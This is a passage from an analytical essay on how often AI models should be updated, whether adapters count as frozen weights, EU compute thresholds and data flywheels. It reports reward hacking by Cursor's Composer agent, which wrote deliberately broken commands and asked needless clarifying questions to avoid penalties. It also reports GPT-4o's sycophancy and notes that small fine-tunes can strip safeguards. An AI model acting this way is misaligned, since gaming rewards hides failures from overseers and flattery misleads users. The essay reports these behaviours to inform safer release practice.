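Old notes can also weaken a new version's refusals, as they did with Shao and colleagues' coding agent. A developer can't test a new version with every customer's files, but it could test each one with a sample of notes from long-running deployments.

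### The best interval in a simple model

Suppose a model causes no loss on the day of its release, and the daily loss from its being out of date then grows by g dollars each day. Each update costs C dollars to train and test, and the developer releases one every T days. The daily loss rises from zero to gT before each update, so it averages gT/2. Spreading the cost of the update over the interval adds C/T:

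average daily cost = gT/2 + C/T

A short interval makes the first term small and the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2C/g)

If g is $10,000 and C is $2 million, the best interval is 20 days and the average cost is $200,000 a day. If C falls to $20,000, the best interval is 2 days and the average cost is $20,000 a day. Because the best interval is proportional to the square root of C, updates have to become 100 times cheaper to justify releasing them ten times as often. At the same g, a five-hour interval would be best only if an update cost about $217.

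C includes testing, which may not get cheaper as fast as training does. If half of the $2 million pays for expert evaluators and training becomes free, the best interval falls only from 20 days to 14.

The cost also changes slowly around its lowest point. With the $2 million update, waiting 40 days instead of 20 would raise the developer's cost from $200,000 to $250,000 a day. An extra three weeks of testing is therefore less expensive than it may seem, before counting any customers who leave for a competitor.

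Good notes and search tools would make an old model cheaper to keep, which would lengthen the best interval. If they prevented three quarters of the loss, g would fall to $2,500, the best interval would be 40 days, and the average cost would halve to $100,000 a day.

### What the model leaves out

A developer rarely knows g in advance, and g is probably not constant. The loss can jump when a popular software library changes and then stay level for months. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that the cost of keeping an old model rises only when the change affects what users ask. For example, a new version of a library does not harm a customer who never uses it.

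In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) deal with this uncertainty by forecasting how well the current model and possible replacements will perform. Their method retrains only when the expected improvement justifies the cost, and it did better than existing methods on seven classification datasets. They point out that systems that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data retrain far too often if retraining is expensive. The models they tested were much smaller than a chatbot, but retraining a large model too often would cost far more.

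The most serious omission is the small chance that an update causes a severe failure. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that tests miss and that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million per release, which belongs in C. This raises the cost of an update from $20,000 to $1.02 million and the best interval from 2 days to about 14. A developer that ignored the risk and released every 2 days would face average costs of $520,000 a day, compared with about $143,000 at the 14-day interval.

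This calculation assumes that every release is equally risky, however small the change. If the risk is instead proportional to how much the weights change, ten small updates are together about as dangerous as one large one. The expected damage per day is then the same at any interval, and a 2-day interval is best again. Neither assumption is obviously right, because small updates are probably safer individually, but each release brings some fixed risk, such as a mistake in the reward or in the deployment software.

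The damage may also affect people other than the developer. A company that counts only its own losses could rationally choose 2 days when 14 would be better overall. Competition also encourages the shorter period, especially if early access to usage data gives a company an advantage.

### How Cursor releases several versions a day

Cursor first used this kind of rapid training on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor turns programmers' decisions to accept or ignore suggestions into rewards.

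Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so training encourages it. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether the model can make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

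It took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The improvement was mainly that Tab interrupted them with fewer unwanted suggestions.

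Cursor then applied the method to Composer, which edits files and runs commands by itself. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that after this training Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but they came from real users, whose behaviour Cursor finds harder to simulate than their computers.

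Cursor deploys Composer frequently to collect fresh attempts, because this form of reinforcement learning works best when the attempts it learns from come from the current weights. Once the weights change, the old attempts show what a slightly different model did, and training on them is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. This differs from the reason for updating in the simple model, since Composer would not become badly out of date in an afternoon.

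Composer also learned to exploit two faults in its reward:

- Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so a broken command could never earn a negative reward. Training therefore taught Composer to write broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because it would have written no code to penalise. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

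The second fault resembles Tab's rule, under which showing nothing scores zero. That rule suits an autocomplete tool, because the programmer loses very little when it shows nothing, but an agent that keeps asking questions has not done its job. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to notice, because users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for broken commands but less reassuring for behaviour that users like, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT.

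### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

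OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

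The trial with users was a poor check on this mistake because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores better in a trial that counts ratings. Cursor's figures for accepted edits and dissatisfied replies may have a similar weakness. A developer needs at least some tests that measure something other than what it rewards in training.

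By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for up to five days, and could have had it for longer if OpenAI had not kept an earlier checkpoint that it knew to be better.

A slower schedule alone would not have prevented the failure, because OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. After the failure, it added sycophancy to its release checks and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when its metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, so that users could report problems before the full release.

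### Which tests fit into five hours

Cursor's five hours include collecting data, training and deployment, so testing gets only part of that time. Automated tests can still cover a lot, because a developer can run them on many machines at once. The time they need depends on how rare the failure is. If a failure occurs in a fraction r of attempts, a tester needs about 3/r attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose each attempt takes a minute and the developer can run 1,000 at a time:

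| Test | Does it fit into five hours? |
|---|---|
| Standard coding problems and harmful requests | Yes |
| Finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts | Yes, in about 3 minutes |
| Finding a failure that occurs once in a million attempts | No, it would take about 50 hours, though ten times as many machines would bring this down to 5 |
| Completing a task that takes the model a whole day | No, because extra machines can't shorten a single attempt |
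| Comparing acceptance rates on live users | Yes, for a product with enough traffic |
| Measuring effects that build up over weeks of conversation | No |
| Expert testing by people inside or outside the company | A quick trial at most |

For a product like Tab, sending 1% of requests to a new version for one hour would give more than 160,000 results. But even millions of results won't reveal a fault that nobody has decided to look for, as happened with GPT-4o. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* similarly says that existing benchmarks are poor measures of a model's communication style and of how much effort it puts into a task.

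Quick tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it and accepts a loss of up to 1% in some ability. A five-hour cycle allows 144 releases in 30 days. If every release lost the full 1%, the model would keep only 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 23%, of its original ability, even though every checkpoint had passed. The developer could prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference version.

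### How often is too often?

A release works like a freeze only if the version lasts long enough for the developer to complete its slowest important test, notice problems in use and roll back if necessary. The shortest safe interval between releases therefore depends on the risk. With GPT-4o, OpenAI needed about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem and about another day to remove it. If it had released a new version every day, two or three more would have followed before it understood what was wrong with the first. Those versions might have had the same fault, and OpenAI would have had more trouble working out which change caused it. On this evidence, an interval of less than about a week seems hard to defend for consumer chatbots, unless each update is very small.

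Tests for dangerous abilities may take longer. If experts needed three weeks to evaluate a model, a developer that produced a new version every five hours would produce about 100 versions before the experts finished. The developer could start evaluating each version as soon as it was ready, but every version would still be three weeks old at release, and the developer would have to pay for about 100 evaluations at once.

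A better arrangement would use two schedules. The developer could release small updates after quick tests, run the full evaluation every month or two, and limit how far the weights may move between full evaluations. If the full evaluation found a serious problem, the developer would return to the last version that passed it. This would keep many of the benefits of a freeze if developers had a reliable way to measure drift. Without the limit, a model that changes every few hours is close to CodeBot for any risk the quick tests don't cover, even though each version has a name and fixed weights.

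Cursor's own interval may get longer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that the company was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to extend it again. This is because agents are taking on longer tasks, and Cursor can't learn from a user's reaction until the task is finished. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the computing infrastructure, added that mistakes do more harm with live users than in simulation. A model can fail most of 128 attempts at a simulated task without affecting anyone, but a user sees only one attempt and has to live with the result.

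## Whether adapters and fine-tunes count as keeping weights frozen

Suppose a laboratory buys an assistant that runs on an openly available model. The vendor has trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to teach it how this laboratory prepares slides. The file that holds the base model is identical to the one that evaluators tested, but the assistant now calls a dot a macrophage when the tested model would have called it debris. The vendor can truthfully say that the base model has not changed, but the weights that produce the answer have, because they now include the adapter.

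They can both be right because "unchanged" has at least four meanings:

- The base file is identical to the one that evaluators tested.
- All the weights that the software loads are identical to the tested ones, including any adapter.
- The system's behaviour stays within the range that the tests covered, whatever happens to its weights.
- The system does not learn after release, so nothing it meets in use affects its weights.

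Existing definitions don't settle whether adapters and fine-tunes count as keeping weights frozen. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found the boundary between a model and the system around it unclear. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system adds other components, such as an interface. On a plain reading of this definition, an adapter would be part of the model because it consists of trained parameters.

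### Five cases

| Case | Same base file? | Same loaded weights as in the tests? | Behaviour within the tested range? | No learning after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's adapter, trained once and tested | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes |
| One customer's adapter, retrained every night | Yes | No | Only if somebody tests it every night | No |
| An adapter shared by many customers, trained once and tested | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not for every customer's work | Yes |
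| A fine-tune merged into the base and then tested | No | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes |
| In-Cell Learning, a method from 2026 | Yes, for a while | No | Unknown until somebody tests it again | No |

An operator can keep an adapter separate or merge it into the base weights in advance. The model gives the same answers either way, apart from rounding, but only merging produces a new base file. Comparing base files therefore shows how the operator stores the weights and how easily it can undo the change, but not how the model behaves.

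An adapter that learns every night resembles the imaginary CodeBot if nobody tests it. With tests, it is more like Cursor's Composer, because each version stays frozen until the next one replaces it a day later.

When customers share an adapter, a mistake it learns reaches all of them, but the vendor has one system to test instead of one per customer. If the shared adapter also keeps learning from all of them, there is little point in calling the base model frozen, because each update gives every customer new weights, just as updating the base would.

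### Learning inside the rounding error

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a way to teach a model new facts without changing the file its developer released. Their method uses the rounding in compressed models, which often store each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose the neighbouring values that a block can store are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is rounded to 0.20, so software could run the model with a weight of 0.23 and it would still round to the stored value.

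The method trains this hidden offset:

weight in use = stored weight + room × tanh(s × adapter entry)

The room is the distance to the nearer rounding boundary, which is just under 0.05 here. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot push the weight across the boundary. The adapter entry comes from multiplying two small matrices, as in an ordinary adapter, and s sets how sharply the weight responds to that entry.

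The stored codes and scales stay fixed, but the weights the model computes with change. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. Deleting that file restores the released model exactly. The method taught published releases of Qwen3 and Gemma models between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts.

Liu and colleagues claim only that the tested version remains available as a fixed reference, not that its test results still apply to the updated model. Their results justify this caution. Over six successive updates, scores on three general benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7. In another experiment, they took a training run that had gone badly wrong and clipped its weights to fit inside the rounding boundaries. The resulting model would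 still have passed a check of the base file, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, while a working model in the same study scored below 30.

The file cannot stay the same forever, because each update uses up some of the room. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, an update typically left 78% to 85% of the previous room. When too little remains, the operator rounds the current weights to make a new file, which Liu and colleagues call a major version. They recommend declaring and measuring each one. But an operator that tested only major versions would miss most of the damage. Making a new file lowered average benchmark scores by only about 0.8 points, whereas the HellaSwag score fell 8.2 points after the first update, which left the file unchanged.

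### How little it takes to change safety behaviour

A very small set of added weights can change how safely a model behaves. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) kept the base weights frozen and trained 50-token soft prompts, which they call patches. For Llama-2-7B, a patch has about 205,000 learned numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and would fit in less than half a megabyte.

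The researchers trained these patches to imitate safer models, first on the safer models' answers and then on pairs that contrasted a safe answer with the original model's unsafe one. The patches reduced toxic language and gender bias and improved refusals of harmful requests, with results close to those of the safer models. A written instruction to give safe or fair answers reduced toxicity and bias much less. Standard adapters produced similar gains but added about 200 times as many weights.

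Arif and colleagues made their models safer, but a developer could train a patch on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. Larger adapters can do harm, since Domingues and colleagues used them to produce emergent misalignment. A vendor therefore can't skip safety tests just because an adapter is small.

### What a bound on updates can guarantee

Developers would have less need to test each new adapter if they could prove in advance that no permitted update would do harm. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a safe range for each weight. They prove that the model will keep at least a stated accuracy on a chosen task as long as every weight stays within its range. Software then clips any later update to fit these ranges, whatever data or training method produced it.

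The two-weight model that illustrated forgetting, w₁ × a + w₂ × b, also shows how this limits learning. If both weights must stay within 0.05 of their old value of 1, the model's answer on the old task stays between 1.9 and 2.1, close to the correct 2. But it learns almost nothing of the new task, where the correct answer is 3 when a is 1 and b is 0, and the highest answer it can now give is 1.05. The weights that solve both tasks, 3 and −1, are far outside the permitted range.

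The guarantee also needs a margin, because the developer can check only a sample of cases:

worst error on the sample ≤ permitted error − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β at 5%, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer must show that no permitted update would produce an error rate above 6.1% on the sample.

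In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task in advance to decide which weights needed to be able to change. A vendor could do this for a planned update, but not for whatever a customer later teaches the model.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got useful guarantees on two text tasks, detecting hate speech and judging whether reviews were positive, but they updated only one final layer, which sorted a frozen language model's output into categories. The calculated bounds become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers may end up with almost no freedom to change. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote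 that they knew of no technique for bounding in advance how much fine-tuning changes a general-purpose model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

In-Cell Learning limits how far each weight can move, but this does not give a usable limit on how much the model's behaviour can change. Liu and colleagues underestimated the effect of random changes within the permitted ranges by a factor of 16 to 383.

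### The European Union's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting its training. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) gave its answer in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the following as a sign of such a change:

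compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations in training. If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company above the threshold has to document only its modification, but if the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

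The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider trains its own model further, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, though the provider must keep its documentation up to date. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, who counts as having modified it may depend on who controls the weights.

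The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. None of the July 2026 amendments to the Act described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changes the one-third threshold. The threshold could still change, because the Commission listed a review of compute thresholds among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

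Very little fine-tuning comes near the threshold. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations at the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado weakened this model's refusals with 15,000 harmless examples. Even at 500 tokens per example and ten passes through the data, that would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/67,000 of the threshold. A company that repeated this training every night would need more than 180 years to reach the threshold, if regulators added the updates together.

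The effect of training on a model's behaviour depends more on what the model learned than on how much compute was used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a compute threshold would miss a small fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards, and that a company could stop training just below the limit. A threshold could also catch a long training run on more of the same kind of text, which might hardly change how the model behaves.

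The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that other criteria could make a change significant. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a more direct approach, comparing the abilities of the original and modified models or their answers to the same questions. This is slower and more expensive, and somebody still has to decide how much difference is too much. A company can estimate compute before training begins, which makes it a reasonable way to decide who should file documents. But a modifier that stays below the threshold has no evidence that the model still behaves as it did in the tests.

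### The demand for separate weights

The start-up Engram trains adapters for individual teams on their documents, conversations with AI agents and feedback. Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they are working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey, and describe their models as "always training". They argue that much of what a company knows is private and will never be in a general model's training data, and that one set of weights can't suit every company because companies disagree about how to do the same task.

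Biderman says that a model trained on a team's records can answer some questions in about 100 tokens, while a leading model would use 100,000 to search through files. Savings that large would quickly pay for an adapter. But he is describing his own product and gives no test results. He also concedes that facts which change often are hard to keep current in weights. Engram expects its models to keep using notes and search tools, so the adapters would add to external memory without replacing it.

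Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, which is easiest with open models. OpenAI has sold a more limited service for some of its models, including GPT-4o. The customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains and hosts the new version. The customer's software can call that version, but the customer never receives the weights. Each training job produces a fixed version, so a customer who wants it to learn more has to order another job. The service does not cover GPT-6 Astra, so businesses can adapt that model only through instructions and notes.

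A company that sells adapters has a reason to prefer a definition of "frozen" that covers only the base model's file, since it could then retrain its adapters every night and still advertise a frozen model.

### Which definition to use

A customer who compares base files and finds the original intact can delete an adapter and return to the tested model. However, this comparison provides almost no evidence of safety.

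The best definition of frozen weights for a norm is that all the loaded weights are the ones evaluators tested, because this is what anyone relying on an evaluation report needs to know. A customer's adapter counts as frozen if it was tested together with the base model and neither has changed since. The same goes for a merged fine-tune. An adapter that is updated nightly counts as frozen only until the next update, and needs new tests after each one.

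Measuring behaviour is the best way to decide whether a changed model needs a full new evaluation. It can also catch changes in behaviour that happen without any change to the weights, such as an agent growing careless because of its notes. But it is expensive, and it can miss any behaviour the tests don't cover.

A rule against learning after release suits a strict freeze, which aims to prevent gradual drift or to keep one customer's data from influencing another's answers. It is stricter than necessary for a company that only wants its test results to remain valid, because that company could allow an update and test again. The rule would still allow an operator to replace one adapter with another trained elsewhere, which would change the deployed system's weights even though the system had learned nothing from use.

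## Whether learning from users gives a compounding advantage

A company that keeps its weights frozen may worry about a competitor that doesn't. If the competitor's model learns from its users, it may get better, attract more users and then learn from them too. Businesspeople call this loop a data flywheel. It has four links:

1. Use of the product yields data that show how to improve it.
2. The data improve the model.
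3. Users notice the improvement.
4. More people use the product, which yields more data.

Users supply data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users, but this loop fades if any step is weak. The economists Hagiu and Wright give several examples in *Is knowledge power?*. The start-up x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Google had a huge store of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder said they were no use for building such an assistant, because none of them recorded a software agent negotiating with a person. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly and then have little more to learn, so Nest's early lead did not keep out competitors such as ecobee. Smart televisions can collect plenty of data on what people watch, but buyers care more about the picture than about recommendations. People who know that another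 product has improved may still not bother to switch.

### How quickly the gains shrink

Suppose each doubling of a developer's data cuts its model's errors by 10%. After d doublings:

error rate = starting error rate × 0.9ᵈ

A company with ten times as much data as its rival is about 3.3 doublings ahead, so it makes about 30% fewer errors. If both then collect a thousand times as much data, the leader still makes 30% fewer errors, but the difference is much smaller in absolute terms:

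| | Rival's data | Leader's data | Rival's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million sessions | 10 million | 20% | 14.1% | 5.9 points |
| Later | 1 billion sessions | 10 billion | 7.0% | 4.9% | 2.1 points |

Whether users care about the last two percentage points of accuracy depends on how serious an error would be for them. Few people would switch chatbots for that gain, but Hagiu and Wright point out that in self-driving cars, going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy is very valuable.

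A lead in data compounds only if better results bring in enough new users. Suppose doubling a company's data cuts its errors by 10%, and this attracts 5% more users. Those users supply 5% more data, which cuts errors by another 0.7% and attracts another 0.4% of users. Later rounds add very little, so the total gain in users is about 5.4%. The loop would sustain itself only if a 10% cut in errors doubled the number of users.

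### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, that compete on price for the same customers in one period after another. The value of a firm's product to a customer is:

value = s + f(N)

Here s is what the product would be worth without any learning, and f(N) is what learning has added after N periods of serving customers. Either firm can sell below cost for a while to gain experience that will pay off later. The entrant wins if its product is better than the incumbent's, leaving learning aside, by at least Δ:

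Δ = (1 − δ) × sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of δʲ × [f(incumbent's N + j) − f(entrant's N + j)]

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar received next period. Δ is therefore a weighted average of the lead the incumbent would have from learning, now and in the future, if each firm could keep learning. Earlier periods get more weight.

For example, suppose learning adds $2 of value per period for five periods and then stops. The incumbent has already gained the full $10, and the entrant is starting from zero. If the entrant served the customers, the incumbent's lead would shrink by $2 each period and be gone after five. With δ at 0.9, Δ is $2.63. The entrant can overcome the $10 lead with a product that is only $2.63 better in other ways, because it can charge less while it catches up. It may need even less if its algorithm will eventually get more value out of the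 data.

This assumes that the entrant can afford the early losses, that everyone knows how the products will improve, and that prices can fall. If both products are free, customers compare what they get today, and the entrant has to make up the whole $10. An incumbent's data may therefore protect it better in web search or free chatbots than in paid products.

So far the firm has used what it learns from each customer to improve the product for all of them, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. In within-user learning, what the firm learns from a customer improves the product only for that customer. The incumbent then has no advantage in competing for new customers, because it knows as little about them as its rivals do. But the longer existing customers stay, the more they lose by leaving. In the example, someone who has used the product for five periods would lose $10 worth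 of learned improvements by switching.

Δ is the same in both cases because the entrant can compensate each customer for the loss with a discount. The winner earns less from within-user learning, however, because customers who foresee being tied to one firm demand a lower price at the start. Incumbents are best protected when they have both kinds of learning. Customers then want the product that most other people will choose, because its shared part will improve fastest and switching later will be costly.

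### Evidence from web search

Researchers have studied the value of usage data longest in web search, where clicks are evidence of which results were useful. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries, varying only the share of its past search records it used, from 0.1% to 100%. Research assistants and online workers rated the results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine they came from.

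For popular queries, quality stopped rising once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. Rare queries, which each came up about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic. Their results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. So data can matter a great deal to a small entrant, although the experiment could not show whether more data alone would have made Cliqz's results as good as Google's.

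Lei, Chen and Sen (2023), in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, ran a field experiment with a Chinese company that drew some of its search suggestions from the market leader. According to Klein and colleagues, cutting off that supply reduced clicks on the company's suggestions by 4.6%.

These experiments concern the second link, from data to quality. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; results first published in 2025) also examines whether better results bring in users. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop search users in the United States, 96% of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

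When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept it when they could later choose freely. Many people evidently stay with Google because they have never tried Bing, and more user data would not change this.

The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people paid to use Bing. These people rated the results as worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points compared with the others who were paid to use it. The true fall could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

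Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing through their first year. They counted only changes in clicks that resulted from changes in the ranking, because people who search for a news story early may click more than those who search later. The share of users who clicked the top result rose by about the same amount each time the number of past searches doubled. With Google's data, the share of Bing users who click the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

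The researchers then simulated the whole loop. Giving Bing the data left Google's share of the desktop market at 88.9% and benefited the average user by one cent a year. When something else, such as a new default, changed the market shares, feedback through data enlarged the change by only about 1%. On these figures, learning from users gives a search engine very little compounding advantage.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and it relies on strong assumptions. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied the search records. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation. Still, their findings are compatible with the Cliqz experiment, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz and so had less to gain from additional data, and because people respond only weakly to better search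 results.

### The data-sharing remedy against Google

A court case could test this in the real market. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share its search index and user search data with qualified competitors (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). He excluded Google's advertising data and set the price of the shared data at Google's marginal cost (Hughes Hubbard, *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*). The obligations last six years (PPC Land, *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*).

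In his opinion, published by the Department of Justice, the judge refused to order screens that ask people to choose a search engine. Simulations by Allcott and colleagues suggest that such a screen would reduce Google's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default for two weeks before showing the screen would reduce it by about 15 points, because people would have tried Bing.

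Data sharing can also leave customers worse off in Hagiu and Wright's model. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to cut its prices to win customers now. This happens only when the entrant's product is already good enough that it would otherwise have competed hard.

Both sides have appealed. Google has asked for a pause in the data-sharing requirement, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, while the government wants tougher remedies. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If sharing goes ahead and Google's market share doesn't change, the result will be hard to interpret, because the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the judge cut back the government's data proposals so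 much that they may not work.

### What carries over to AI models

A chatbot conversation is usually a less informative record than a search. Clicking a search result takes no extra effort and is a fairly clear sign of what was useful, whereas someone who closes a chat may be satisfied or may have given up. In the lecture *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) noted that chatbot companies were making progress by asking users to rate answers or choose between two. But ratings can mislead, and OpenAI found that user ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Coding assistants get better signals because programmers keep some edits and delete others.

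Developers also can't train on everything users send them. As of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let users of their consumer chatbots opt out of training on their conversations, and neither company trained on business customers' data by default. Hagiu notes that OpenAI and others sell businesses customised models that keep each customer's data separate. A lesson from one law firm therefore cannot improve the model another firm uses, which rules out across-user learning for much of the most valuable work. Within-user learning is still possible, and Hagiu expects it to make switching expensive for companies with customised models.

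Usage data also have substitutes, such as simulated tasks. Cursor has more reason than most companies to stress the value of usage data, yet Jackson and colleagues write that coding models are trained primarily on simulated tasks, and that this has worked very well. Because users are harder to simulate than code, data from real use should be most valuable for learning taste and working habits, and least valuable for skills that a program can grade.

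Competitors can also copy improvements without the data behind them. Harrington and colleagues' small model, for example, learned its Gmail tasks from examples of a stronger model completing them successfully. A developer can forbid customers from training competing models on its model's answers, but it can't easily tell which ones do. Imitation works less well for rare cases, because the competitor has to know which questions to ask.

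The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. That gap reflects all of the leaders' advantages, including computing power and staff, so usage data probably accounts for only part of it. The comparison is imperfect because the makers of open models have users of their own and may have copied the leaders' answers. Open models also help companies that have users but no model of their own, as Kimi K2.5 helped Cursor.

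The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* concludes that in generative AI, the right kind of data matters more than vast amounts of user data. The Mercatus Center is a market-oriented institute that argues against new regulation here, but the evidence from search mostly supports this conclusion. Knowledge that exists only inside one organisation, such as how a laboratory prepares its slides, is the exception, because no simulation or rival model can supply it.

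### Owning the data and using them at once

Owning usage data and putting them into the weights immediately are separate advantages. A developer that freezes its model's weights between versions still has the data, and only has to wait until the next version to train on them.

The delay may matter very little. Suppose two companies have equally many users and two years of data each. One updates its weights continuously, while the other releases a new version every 60 days. Leaving aside the time needed for training and tests, the slower company's model lacks 30 days of data on average, or about 4% of the total. If each doubling of data cuts errors by 10%, its model makes about 0.6% more errors. A competitor with a tenth of the data would make 42% more:

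| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All the data, continuous updates | 10.0% |
| All the data, a new version every 60 days | 10.06% |
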